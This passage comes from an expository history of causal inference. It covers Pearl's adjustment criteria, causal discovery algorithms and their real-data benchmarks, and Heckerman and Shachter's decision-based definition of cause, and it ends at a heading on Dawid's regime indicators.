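In the hospital example, one finds the effect of the drug by computing recovery rates separately for severe and mild patients and averaging them. Statisticians call this adjusting for severity. In a larger graph it is less obvious which variables to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion gives two conditions that are together sufficient. A set of variables $Z$ will do for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if

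- no variable in $Z$ is a descendant of $X$, and
- $Z$ blocks, in the sense of d-separation, every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow into $X$.

Then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The paths in the second condition enter $X$ "through the back door", and they carry association that $X$ does not cause. The set need not contain the confounder. If doctors decide on treatment solely from a scan, the back-door path is Treatment ← Scan ← Severity → Recovery, and adjusting for the scan blocks it even if nobody recorded the severity. However, every scan result must include some patients who got the drug and some who didn't. If everyone with a bad scan gets the drug, the records can't show how such patients would do without it.

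*Causation and Statistical Inference* (Glymour, 2009) recounts a case that helps explain the first condition. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants to its graduate programmes, although the rates within each department were the same. Women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Comparing applicants within departments shows only whether departments treated men and women differently. It doesn't give the total effect of sex on admission, because the department is a descendant of the applicant's sex.

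Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. Suppose that wealthy people get the drug more often, that people with a bad diet recover less often, that both groups have their cholesterol tested more often, and that none of these things has any other effect. The test is then a common effect of wealth and diet on the path Treatment ← Wealth → Test ← Diet → Recovery, and adjusting for it opens this path, which is otherwise blocked. The test is also associated with both treatment and recovery, and a common rule of thumb is to adjust for any such variable. Glymour warns that this rule is unsound and can make estimates worse.

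### Unmeasured confounders

If nobody recorded the severity, or anything else that blocks the back-door path, the hospital's records are compatible with a wide range of effects. Half of the patients didn't get the drug, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered if they had, so the recovery rate if everyone got the drug lies between 0.29 and 0.79. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody got it is between 0.36 and 0.86. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from −0.57 to +0.43, and a larger sample would not narrow this range.

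The best remedy is a randomised trial. If a coin decides who gets the drug, Severity has no arrow into Treatment, and the observed recovery rates equal the rates under intervention. If some patients don't take what the coin assigns them, the assignment can still serve as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose patients assigned to the drug are 60 percentage points more likely to take it and 6 points more likely to recover. If the drug has the same effect on everyone, it raises the recovery rate by $6/60$, or 10 percentage points. Pearl notes that without such an assumption, an instrument generally gives only bounds on the effect.

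Sometimes one can instead measure a variable through which the cause acts. In Pearl's example, an unobserved gene may make people both crave nicotine and develop lung cancer. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking. In the invented figures that follow, half the population smokes, and 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

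| | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Non-smokers | 0.34 | 0.14 |

1. The effect of smoking on tar has no confounder, so one can read it off directly: 0.9 against 0.1.
2. The effect of tar on cancer has a back-door path through smoking and the gene, which adjusting for smoking blocks. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives 0.40 with tar and 0.20 without.
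3. Combining the two, the cancer rate would be $0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.38$ if everyone smoked and 0.22 if nobody did.

The observed rates are 0.44 among smokers and 0.16 among non-smokers, so in this example the gene accounts for almost half of the difference. This method, the front-door criterion, gives the right answer without any data on the gene, but it assumes there is no other route from smoking to cancer.

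Pearl also gave three rules for turning expressions with $do$ into ordinary probabilities. They give the conditions for ignoring an observation, replacing an action with an observation, or ignoring an action. He left open whether the rules are enough to derive every effect that the graph and the data determine. In 2009 Glymour reported a proof that Pearl's procedure is as informative as possible. All of this takes the graph as given, and Pearl concedes that observational studies can't usually test its causal assumptions.

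### From data to graphs

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wanted to know how much of the graph one can learn from data. Learning the graph this way requires assumptions that connect causes with independences.

Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of all variables that are not its direct or indirect effects, given its direct causes. This is the independence rule for Bayesian networks with "parents" replaced by "direct causes", which makes it a claim about the world. The condition holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent. The graph must also include every common cause of its variables. If it omitted the cat, for example, an allergic attack and scratches on the furniture would be dependent even though neither causes the other.

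Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the only independences in the data are those that d-separation implies. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, call it "no fine-tuning", because any other independence would disappear if the numbers in the tables changed slightly. The hospital data would violate faithfulness if doctors gave the drug to 62.5 percent of severe patients and 37.5 percent of mild patients. The recovery rate would then be exactly 0.65 with or without the drug, because the drug's benefit and the effect of severity would cancel out.

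With both assumptions, and no hidden common causes, a typical discovery algorithm has three steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line. Then remove the line between any two that are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables.
2. Find each pair of unjoined variables that both have a line to a third. If the third was not in the set that made them independent, it is a common effect, so point both arrows at it.
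3. Add any further arrowheads that are needed to avoid loops and additional common effects.

With enough data from the sneezing network, the algorithm would find the right four lines and the arrows from Cold and Cat allergy into Sneezing. It could not direct the lines joining Cat to Cat allergy and to Scratched furniture, because three Markov equivalent graphs remain. With data from the hospital that treats 62.5 and 37.5 percent, it would wrongly conclude that the drug and the recovery both cause the severity, because Treatment and Recovery are independent there until one knows the severity.

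Background knowledge can narrow the set of possible graphs. Wood and Spekkens suppose that smoking and lung cancer are independent given tar. Three graphs fit, but if tar never appears before a person smokes, only the chain from smoking to tar to cancer remains. Other algorithms allow for hidden common causes, so the graphs they return are less definite. Glymour describes a method from 2006 that finds a single graph without assuming faithfulness, as long as there are no hidden variables, the effects are linear and the disturbances don't follow a bell curve.

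Researchers have proved that many of these algorithms converge on the truth as the sample grows. For the algorithms that rely on faithfulness, however, the proofs generally don't establish how large a sample is enough. Whatever the sample size, some effects could be so weak, or so close to cancelling out, that the algorithm would probably miss them.

### What an experiment adds

An intervention can distinguish graphs that no amount of passive observation could. Suppose the visitor's friend decides by the toss of a coin whether to have a cat in the house. With the numbers from the first table of the sneezing network, the three remaining graphs make different predictions for the times when the coin brings in a cat:

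| Graph | Probability of an attack | Probability of scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Cat → Cat allergy, Cat → Scratched furniture | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Cat allergy → Cat → Scratched furniture | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Scratched furniture → Cat → Cat allergy | 0.8 | 0.145 |

In the second graph, the attack is a cause of the cat's presence, so bringing in a cat leaves the probability of an attack at its usual 0.08. In the third, the scratches are a cause of the cat's presence, so bringing in a cat leaves their probability unchanged too. A single experiment on one variable is therefore enough to determine the direction of both arrows. For larger graphs, Glymour reports that randomising several variables at once, independently of each other, greatly reduces the number of experiments needed to find all the causal relations.

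### Causes that produce their effects jointly

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in the 1990s that the causal Markov condition fails for some causes that act by chance. Suppose a factory makes a chemical by a process that also makes a pollutant. On any day the factory runs, the process yields both substances with probability 0.8 and otherwise yields neither. Neither substance causes the other, and the factory is their only common cause. The condition therefore implies that, given that the factory is running, both appear with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, but the actual probability is 0.8.

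Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the condition by arguing that it is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. Roughly, if the chemical doesn't cause the pollutant, changing the chemical alone should leave the pollutant unchanged. Once the state of the factory is fixed, whatever still makes the chemical vary acts like a small intervention on it, so the pollutant should not vary with the chemical. This argument assumes what philosophers call modularity, which means that each variable has its own mechanism and that one can change this mechanism without disturbing the others.

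Cartwright rejects the premise, arguing in *Modularity* that there can be causes without modularity. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged gaps in their first argument and reconstructed it. Cartwright (2006) replied in *From metaphysics to method* that their proof is invalid and that its premise concerns which tests show a relation to be causal, not whether causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

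In practice, one can repair the factory's graph by adding a node, Reaction, that has probability 0.8 when the factory runs and determines both substances. The graph then satisfies the condition and correctly predicts that filtering out the pollutant leaves the yield of the chemical unchanged. An arrow between the two substances would be worse, because it would imply that removing one can change the amount of the other. But if chance operates only when the substances appear, Reaction isn't a separate, earlier event. A modeller who adds such a node whenever the condition fails makes the condition true by convention. This is enough for calculating but does not answer Cartwright's objection.

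### Correlations that no common cause explains

Some correlations in quantum physics can't be explained by a common-cause node alone. In one example, two players in distant laboratories each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and answer yes or no. They win if their answers match, except when both bits are 1, when the answers must differ. The players may agree on a plan beforehand, which is then a common cause of their answers. Any definite plan fails for at least one of the four pairs of bits, because if the answers match for the other three pairs, they also match when both bits are 1. So no plan wins more than 75 percent of the time, and choosing among plans at random doesn't help. This limit is a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Players who base their answers on measurements of entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time, although neither can learn anything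 about the other's bit from their own result.

One could explain this by adding an arrow from one player's bit to the other player's answer, representing an influence faster than light. In general, the second player's answers would then reveal something about the first player's bit. They don't, so the numbers in the model have to be chosen so that the influence cancels out exactly in the second player's answers taken alone. Wood and Spekkens prove that every classical causal model of such correlations needs this kind of fine-tuning, including models in which something hidden influences both the bits and the answers, and models in which causes act backwards in time without creating loops.

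So no ordinary causal graph can explain these correlations while satisfying both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. Discovery algorithms that use only independences can't detect the problem, because the independences are the same whether the players win 75 or 85 percent of the time. This is no reason to distrust causal graphs of drugs and patients, where nobody has seen such correlations.

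### Causal discovery on real data

For everyday data, a bigger concern is whether the algorithms find the right arrows. Researchers long tested them mainly on simulated data, where the true graph is known. Rivers are a rare natural case where it is also known, because water flows from one measuring station to the next. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) used five years of data from more than a thousand stations in Germany. It scored each method by how often it ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On chains of three stations, the best discovery method scored 0.79, while ordering the rivers by size scored 0.81. The most reliable method overall was one of the simplest, a linear test of whether one station's past helps predict another's future. Rivers violate several common assumptions, because rain is a hidden common cause and the time water takes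 to travel between stations varies with its level.

In genetics, researchers can switch off single genes, which in theory should help a great deal in learning causal networks. *CausalBench* (2022), a set of tests on real single-cell data, found that methods that used these interventions did no better than those that ignored them. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) found that some methods recovered small simulated networks almost perfectly. On real cells, the highest scores tended to go to a method that only compares average gene activity with and without each intervention. That method can't separate direct from indirect effects, and the true network is unknown, so its scores don't prove that its graph is right. For the full set of 221 genes, no two methods' graphs overlapped by more than 4.8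 percent, so the other graphs can't all be right either.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included newer methods that learn from many simulated models before they see any real data. Methods that did well on simulated models did not reliably do well on real tables. The two best methods often changed from one kind of simulated model to another, and again on real data. A newer method may also score well partly because the test models resemble the ones it learned from.

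None of these comparisons shows which assumption fails. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, using 31 quarters of data on 2,901 American companies. Experts had judged which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect which items in the accounts. For each action, simple correlations over time ranked the direct effects above the others with a score of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best discovery method. The researchers then ran a statistical test that conditioned on the causes the experts had listed. If the graph is complete and the causal Markov condition and faithfulness both hold, this should separate direct effects from other associations. Instead, the score for items such as revenue and cash flow fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and most of the associations that should have disappeared remained.

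The experts' graph may be incomplete, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 effects classed as direct. Forty of the 71 kinds of action in the data were too rare for a simple comparison to detect a small effect reliably, and companies often took several actions in the same quarter, which makes the effects of each action hard to separate. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore don't regard the result as proof that discovery is impossible on such data, and they recommend measuring these properties before running any algorithm.

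## Cause defined through decisions, 1994–1995

The hospital could predict the effect of its drug by deleting the table for Treatment, but only by assuming that the action changed nothing except the treatment and its effects. Heckerman and Shachter (1995) objected that we must already know the causes to tell whether an action meets this condition. Suppose we want to know whether wealth would make a man happy, and we can give him a large sum of stolen money and tell him it is stolen. The gift is an intervention on his wealth alone if he doesn't care how he becomes rich, but if he does care, it also affects his happiness directly. We therefore need to know whether the gift directly affects his happiness before we can call it an intervention on his wealth.

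Pearl had left "intervention" and "disturbance" undefined, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had done the same with "cause". Heckerman and Shachter started instead from Savage's acts, states of the world and consequences. In their first paper on the subject, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, from 1994 and now online as Heckerman and Shachter (2013), they ask "what do we use the notion of causality for?" instead of the old question of what causality is. They answer that we use it to tell what will stay the same when we act.

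### Unresponsiveness

Let $D$ be the decisions a person faces, and let $X(s, d)$ be the value that a variable $X$ takes if the state of the world is $s$ and she chooses act $d$. $X$ is unresponsive to $D$ if

$$X(s, d_1) = X(s, d_2)$$

for every state $s$ she considers possible and every pair of acts $d_1$ and $d_2$. In other words, $X$ would turn out the same whatever she did. If the two values differ in even one possible state, $X$ is responsive to $D$.

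Limited unresponsiveness extends the idea to effects that pass through another variable. $X$ is unresponsive to $D$ in states limited by $Y$ if, for every possible state and pair of acts,

$$Y(s, d_1) = Y(s, d_2) \;\Rightarrow\; X(s, d_1) = X(s, d_2).$$

A change of act that makes no difference to $Y$ then makes no difference to $X$ either.

A set of variables $C$ is a set of causes for $X$ with respect to $D$ if $X$ is unresponsive to $D$ in states limited by $C$ and no proper subset of $C$ meets this condition. $C$ may include decisions but not $X$ itself. Decisions have no causes under this definition because the decision maker controls them.

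To apply the definition, people have to judge what would have happened under an act they didn't choose. Heckerman and Shachter report that decision makers are comfortable with counterfactual questions if the questions are restricted to this form.

### Sixteen kinds of patient

A doctor either recommends a treatment or advises against it. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover. Two acts and four possible outcomes give $4^2 = 16$ states of the world, one for each cell of this table:

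| If the doctor recommends it ↓ / advises against it → | Taken, cured | Taken, not cured | Not taken, cured | Not taken, not cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taken, cured** | always-taker, cured | impossible | complier, always cured | complier, helped |
| **Taken, not cured** | impossible | always-taker, not cured | complier, hurt | complier, never cured |
| **Not taken, cured** | defier, always cured | defier, hurt | never-taker, cured | impossible |
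| **Not taken, not cured** | defier, helped | defier, never cured | impossible | never-taker, not cured |

Compliers follow the doctor's advice and defiers do the opposite. Always-takers take the treatment and never-takers refuse it, whatever the doctor advises. "Helped" patients recover only with the treatment, and "hurt" patients recover only without it.

Cured is responsive to the recommendation, because a complier whom the treatment helps recovers only if the doctor recommends it. The doctor assigns zero probability to the four cells marked impossible, in which the advice would change whether the patient recovers without changing whether she takes the treatment. In the other twelve cells, whenever Taken is the same under both acts, so is Cured. Taken is therefore a cause of Cured with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation is also a cause of Cured, since the definition allows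 remote causes as well as near ones.

Always-takers and never-takers are essential to this test. Suppose every patient were a complier, and the treatment were useless but a doctor's encouragement cured people. Taken would then differ between the two acts in every possible state, so the condition for limited unresponsiveness would hold trivially, and Taken would count as a cause of Cured. Exposing the mistake would require considering a further act, such as recommending the treatment but secretly giving the patient a dummy pill.

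### Telling whether an intervention is clean

Using these definitions, Heckerman and Shachter call a decision a direct intervention on $X$ if $X$ is responsive to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by $X$. A direct intervention is atomic if the options are to leave $X$ alone or to set $X$ to any of its values.

The gift of stolen money fails this test if, in some possible state, the man already considers himself wealthy and is happy, but would be unhappy if he received the money. If he is certain to be poor without the gift and rich with it, the gift again passes too easily, and one has to compare it with another act. An honest gift of the same sum would leave him just as rich but happier, which shows that the stolen money also affects his happiness in some way other than by making him rich.

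A doctor who pays patients a little to take a treatment probably intervenes only on Taken. A large payment doesn't qualify, because patients may spend it on better health care. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a 1995 conference paper by the same authors that is now online as Heckerman and Shachter (2013), compares two ways of making sure that a patient gets a drug. Injecting it without her knowledge is a clean intervention if the drug has no placebo effect. Physically forcing her to take it may not be, because the force could make her worse.

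*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016), a later essay in honour of Pearl, illustrates the danger with an old horror story. A man wishes for wealth on a magic monkey's paw. He means to intervene only on his wealth, but the wish comes true through the death of his son. A more everyday example is a software upgrade that fixes the known bugs but introduces new ones.

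### When arrows and causes disagree

Any variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also independent of it, provided that the choice is no evidence about the state of the world. But a variable can be independent of a decision and still be responsive to it. Suppose you bet on heads or tails, and someone who doesn't know your bet tosses a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, you would win with one bet and lose with the other, so winning is responsive to the bet, and the bet is a cause of winning. But the chance of winning is one half whichever bet you make, so a diagram with no node for the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. It would need the arrow if the coin were slightly biased.

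An influence diagram can also need an arrow between two variables when a third variable already accounts for the whole effect. Suppose that a gene with two equally common variants influences both how patients react to advice and how they react to the treatment. In this invented example, there are no defiers and the treatment hurts nobody:

| Share of patients | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
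| Complier | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always-taker | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Never-taker | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Helped by the treatment | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always cured | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Never cured | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Among patients with the same gene variant, the reaction to advice is independent of the reaction to the treatment. Of the patients who take the treatment, 72.5 percent recover if the doctor recommends it and 80 percent recover if the doctor advises against it. The second rate is higher because only always-takers take the treatment against advice, and three-quarters of them have variant A, for which the treatment works better. Although the recommendation affects recovery only through whether patients take the treatment, Cured and the recommendation are dependent given Taken, so a diagram without the gene needs an arrow from the recommendation to Cured.

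Heckerman and Shachter stated in 1994 that limited unresponsiveness implies conditional independence. In 1995 they said that it does not, and gave a counterexample involving a gene. They concluded that an ordinary influence diagram does not adequately represent cause, though it is enough for choosing the best act.

### Mapping variables and canonical form

To represent causes accurately, Heckerman and Shachter use mapping variables to separate what a decision can change from what it can't. Here $r$ is the recommendation, $t$ is Taken and $c$ is Cured. The value of the mapping variable $t(r)$ is a function from recommendations to what the patient does, so its four possible values are complier, defier, always-taker and never-taker. The mapping variable $c(t)$ likewise has the values helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. The recommendation and the kind of patient together determine $t$.

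Savage's state of the world is one large mapping variable, from all the decisions to all the chance variables, and the smaller mapping variables divide it into parts. For example, "complier" and "helped" together identify one of the table's sixteen cells.

If an always-taker recovers, the treatment may have helped her or she may have been going to recover anyway, and no recommendation could distinguish the two cases. The value of $c(t)$ is therefore undefined for her unless the decisions include an atomic intervention on Taken, such as secretly swapping the drug for a placebo. The intervention can be imaginary, but the model must specify what would happen if somebody carried it out.

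A set $C$ contains all the variables through which the decisions affect $X$ exactly when the mapping variable $X(C)$ is unresponsive to the decisions. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of an inverter, a logic circuit component that turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. The mapping variable from its input to its output describes the inverter's condition, such as working or broken. Changing the input changes the output but not this condition.

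An influence diagram is in canonical form if every variable that responds to the decisions is a descendant of a decision, and every descendant of a decision is a deterministic node. All the uncertainty then lies in variables that the decisions can't affect. To construct such a diagram:

1. Draw a node for each variable, and put the chance variables in an order that starts with the unresponsive ones.
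2. Take the responsive variables in turn. For each, find a set of causes among the decisions and the earlier chance variables, and add a mapping variable from those causes. Then make the responsive variable a deterministic node whose parents are the causes and the mapping variable.
3. Draw arrows among the unresponsive variables, including the mapping variables, to represent the dependences between them.

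One can always find causes in the second step, because the decisions themselves are candidates and nothing changes unless at least one of them does. In the doctor's diagram, $r$ and $t(r)$ have arrows into $t$, and $t$ and $c(t)$ have arrows into $c$. The gene has an arrow into each mapping variable, but none into $t$ or $c$.

### Pearl's equations as a special case

Heckerman and Shachter prove that this construction yields Pearl's structural equations if every chance variable has its own atomic intervention, there are no other decisions, and each variable's causes are its parents in Pearl's graph together with its own intervention. The mapping variable then serves as the disturbance $\varepsilon$. In the hospital example, a severely ill patient recovered with the drug if $\varepsilon$ was below 0.5, and without it if $\varepsilon$ was below 0.4. In terms of the mapping variable, a patient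 with $\varepsilon$ below 0.4 is always cured, one with $\varepsilon$ between 0.4 and 0.5 is helped by the drug, and the rest are never cured.

This gives a definite meaning to the requirement that disturbances come from outside the model. They must be unresponsive to the decisions. A modeller can also use the definition to judge whether two disturbances are independent. Pearl's basic version requires independence, while canonical form allows mapping variables to depend on each other. A modeller can convert a diagram in canonical form back into structural equations, but may have to add hidden common causes.

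The models differ in how many numbers they need. In 1994, Balke and Pearl published a "functional model" that also allows dependent mapping variables, though it has no place for other unresponsive variables such as the gene. For the doctor's problem, the counts are as follows:

| Model | What it stores | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence diagram | gene; $t$ given $r$ and gene; $c$ given $t$ and gene | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
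| Canonical form | gene; $t(r)$ given gene; $c(t)$ given gene | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |
| Functional model without the gene | $t(r)$; $c(t)$ given $t(r)$ | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Structural equations with independent disturbances | gene; $t(r, \text{gene})$; $c(t, \text{gene})$ | 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 |

The last model needs so many because there are $2^4 = 16$ functions from two yes-or-no variables to a third. Heckerman and Shachter count the difference between 31 and 13 as a gain in efficiency, which it is if nobody can change the gene. But the larger model can also be used to answer more questions, such as whether a particular patient with variant A would have followed the doctor's advice if she had been born with variant B.

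### What would have happened without the recommendation

Suppose the doctor recommended the treatment, and the patient took it and recovered. Would she have recovered if the doctor had advised against it? The answer depends on what kind of patient she is, and her recovery is evidence about that. With canonical form, one can compute it as follows:

1. Make a second copy of the decision and of every variable that responds to it. The copies share the gene and the mapping variables, which the decision can't affect.
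2. In the original, enter what happened: recommended, taken, cured.
3. In the copy, set the decision to "advise against".
4. Compute the probability of Cured in the copy, by any standard method for Bayesian networks.

When the doctor recommends the treatment, 90 percent of patients with variant A take it, and 90 percent of those recover, so the probability that a patient with variant A does both is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For variant B, the probability is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. With equal numbers of each, the evidence has probability $(0.81 + 0.35)/2 = 0.58$.

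Some of these patients would have recovered even if the doctor had advised against the treatment. The always-takers would still have taken it, and they make up 0.27 of the patients with variant A and 0.05 of those with variant B. Compliers who are always cured make up another $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ of each group. Together, these patients average 0.34 over both variants, so the share who would have recovered anyway is $0.34/0.58 \approx 0.59$. For a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing, the chance of recovering after advice against the treatment is only 0.40.

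The nine numbers in the ordinary influence diagram aren't enough to answer this question. Suppose the treatment does hurt some patients. With variant A, it helps 70 percent of patients and hurts 10 percent, and the other 20 percent are cured with or without it. With variant B, it helps 50 percent and hurts 30 percent, and the other 20 percent are not cured either way. All nine numbers stay the same, but the answer falls to 0.38. As with the hospital's drug, no trial can show which answer is right, and this later led to a dispute over whether counterfactual answers can be tested.

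### The value of learning about a mechanism

Canonical form also offers a way around the problem that troubled the SRI group in 1974: how to value information about something the decision affects. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't observe in advance whether she will get lung cancer, but she could in principle learn the value of the mapping variable from smoking to cancer, because it is unresponsive to her decision. The decision analyst Ronald Howard had proposed a version of canonical form for this purpose in 1990.

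Suppose she values the pleasure of smoking at 10 and avoiding cancer at 100, both in thousands of dollars. She thinks the probability is 0.80 that she won't get cancer whether or not she smokes, 0.15 that she will get it only if she continues, and 0.05 that she will get it in any case. Her expected value is $10 - 0.20 \times 100 = -10$ if she continues and $-0.05 \times 100 = -5$ if she quits, so she should quit.

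If she knew which case was hers, she would quit only if quitting prevented the cancer. Her expected value would be

$$0.80 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (10 - 100) = 3.5.$$

The information is therefore worth $3.5 - (-5) = 8.5$, or \$8,500. Nobody can observe the mapping variable directly, but a laboratory might be able to measure how susceptible her lung tissue is to tobacco smoke, and such a test would be worth at most \$8,500 to her.

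Shachter and Heckerman also consider the value of changing a variable or its mapping variable. Suppose a shop has to stock up for high or low demand, which are equally likely, and makes a profit of 10 if it guesses right and 0 otherwise. With a forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, its expected profit is 7. Fixing the forecast at "high" or "low" would make it useless and reduce the expected profit to 5. The most profitable intervention is on the mapping variable, which determines how the forecast depends on demand. This could make every forecast correct and raise the profit to 10.

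### Causes that change with the decision

Under this definition, "smoking causes cancer" is incomplete until one specifies the decisions it is relative to. Heckerman and Shachter regard this as an advantage. They imagine two ways of changing someone's sex: surgery at birth, or a change of chromosomes at conception. A person may believe that the chromosome change would affect the risk of breast cancer but the surgery wouldn't. For that person, sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the decision about chromosomes, but not with respect to the decision about surgery.

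A variable that no decision can affect is therefore not a cause of anything. If the doctor can only give advice, the gene is not a cause of recovery, although it strongly affects who recovers. To call it a cause, one has to add a decision, possibly imaginary, that would change it, such as gene therapy. What counts as a cause then depends on which therapy one imagines. If the therapy also affects recovery through a side effect, rather than only through the gene, the gene and Taken are no longer a set of causes for Cured.

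This definition saves work for someone who has to make a decision. Heckerman and Shachter point out that the doctor doesn't need a causal explanation for every correlation in the model, whereas Pearl's graph requires one for each. The definition is less natural for a scientist who wants to know why some patients recover, because it makes the gene a cause only once someone has invented, or at least imagined, a suitable therapy.

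The definition can also make two variables causes of each other. In the coin bet, "the bet matches the coin" and "you win" always have the same value, so each is a cause of the other with respect to the bet. If the person tossing the coin might cheat and refuse to pay, you could lose with either bet, even though one of them matches the coin. Matching is then still a cause of winning, but winning is no longer a cause of matching.

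A gas in a cylinder with a movable top is a more serious case, because one can actually set either the pressure or the volume. If the top moves freely, putting weights on it sets the pressure, and the volume responds. Fixing the top in place sets the volume, and the pressure responds. If the gas is air, no heat flows in or out and the change is slow enough, doubling the pressure reduces the volume to 61 percent of its original value, while halving the volume raises the pressure to 2.6 times its original value. The same law of physics governs both changes, but pressure is a cause of volume with respect to the weights, and volume is a cause of pressure with respect to fixing the top.

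Nobody can do both at once, since the top can't be both free and fixed. Pearl's framework gives each variable its own intervention, so it doesn't fit this pair. Heckerman and Shachter can draw a loop-free diagram for each kind of decision, but neither diagram describes the system under both. They left feedback that unfolds over time to later work.

The definition is also subjective, because it refers to the states that a particular person considers possible. Suppose one smoker thinks that smoking causes cancer, and another thinks that a gene causes both the cancer and the pleasure of smoking. Heckerman and Shachter call both of them "correct" as long as they act consistently with their beliefs. The definition helps the two smokers find exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't settle whether smoking causes cancer.

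### Pearl's reply

Pearl disagrees that causal claims should depend on the available decisions. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he objects that factors such as sex and race plainly have consequences, although they don't fit a conception of cause based on experiments. Nobody can set a person's weight directly either. People can only change it through something else, such as what they drink, and different ways of losing weight may affect health differently.

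Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, treats $do(x)$ as an ideal intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out. Its effect can be tested indirectly because it provides information about the effects of variables that people can change. On the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2015), Pearl argued that a single structural model can contain both the effect of obesity itself and the effect of each way of reducing it, as long as the model includes what is special about each.

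Suppose that obesity raises the risk of dying within ten years by 5 percentage points, and that a tax on soft drinks would reduce the share of obese people by 10 percentage points. If the tax acts only through obesity, it lowers the ten-year death rate by half a percentage point. If soft drinks are also bad for the heart, one adds an arrow from soft drinks to death, and the effect of obesity stays the same. In the same way, one can represent the stolen money with an arrow from the gift to wealth and another from the gift to happiness.

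This is convenient because one can reuse the effect of obesity for a policy nobody has tried. But to draw the extra arrow, one must already know that soft drinks harm the heart, which was Heckerman and Shachter's complaint. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, make the complaint more precise. They imagine a researcher, Sofia, who believes that $A$ causes $B$ and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave the distribution of $A$ unchanged. Her colleague Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes too. She replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and accepts the experiment only after he finds an action that does not change $A$.

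Her prediction couldn't fail even if $B$ caused $A$, because she counts an action as the right intervention only if the prediction comes true. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, on this reading of "intervention", every causal Bayesian network that fits the passive observations is also correct about interventions, so no experiment could refute it. They also prove that any rule for matching real actions to interventions becomes circular in this way if it satisfies four appealing requirements. They examine five rules that each give up at least one of these requirements.

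Heckerman and Shachter avoid this circle because one can judge whether a variable is unresponsive without first deciding what causes what. They still start from a causal notion, that an act and a state together determine the consequence. Their definition derives causal relations between chance variables from the relation between acts and their outcomes. This is a reasonable starting point for people who have to choose, because they can't deliberate without some view of what their acts would bring about.

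### Explaining choices, and inferring causes from them

In a later essay, *Why did they do that?*, Shachter and Heckerman agree with Pearl that explaining a decision requires causal reasoning, but argue that one also needs to know the person's options and preferences. For example, a causal model gives the chance that a driver who leaves a parking meter unpaid will be fined. But paying is better only if this chance multiplied by the fine exceeds the price of parking, and the driver may know of a free space nearby. Shachter and Heckerman also suggest that the serpent's temptation, which Eve gives God as her explanation, both made her think God was less likely to find out and made her want the fruit more.

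They add that the real options often don't include a pure $do(x)$, which would set a variable to $x$ with no side effects. For example, a patient would like to set her disease to "absent", but her doctor can only offer treatments.

If causal beliefs, options and preferences together explain a choice, then one might also infer causal beliefs from choices, much as Savage derived probabilities from preferences. Schenone's *Causality: a Decision-Theoretic Foundation* (2020) gives conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when a unique DAG represents them. The graph factorises the person's beliefs, and its arrows point from cause to effect.

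Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024) instead recovers structural equations from preferences between interventions. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between raising interest rates and raising them while also fixing unemployment at 5 percent. If she cares about unemployment, this suggests she believes the higher rates would bring it to 5 percent anyway. If she makes enough such comparisons and her preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function for which she always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

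No central bank can set unemployment directly, so most of these preferences would have to come from questions about imaginary interventions, not observed behaviour. Halpern and Piermont also assume that the person knows what each intervention involves. If someone asked the man in the first example how much he would like his wealth set to "high", he might reasonably need to know where the money came from before he could answer.

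## Regime indicators and the dispute over counterfactuals, 2000–2024

Heckerman and Shachter defined causes through decisions, but they still had to ask what would have happened under an act that nobody chose. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that most decision makers don't need such counterfactuals. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he describes most of what statisticians call causal inference as "assisted decision making", in which someone has to act and wants to know whether data about other people can guide her choice.

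### Two distributions for one headache

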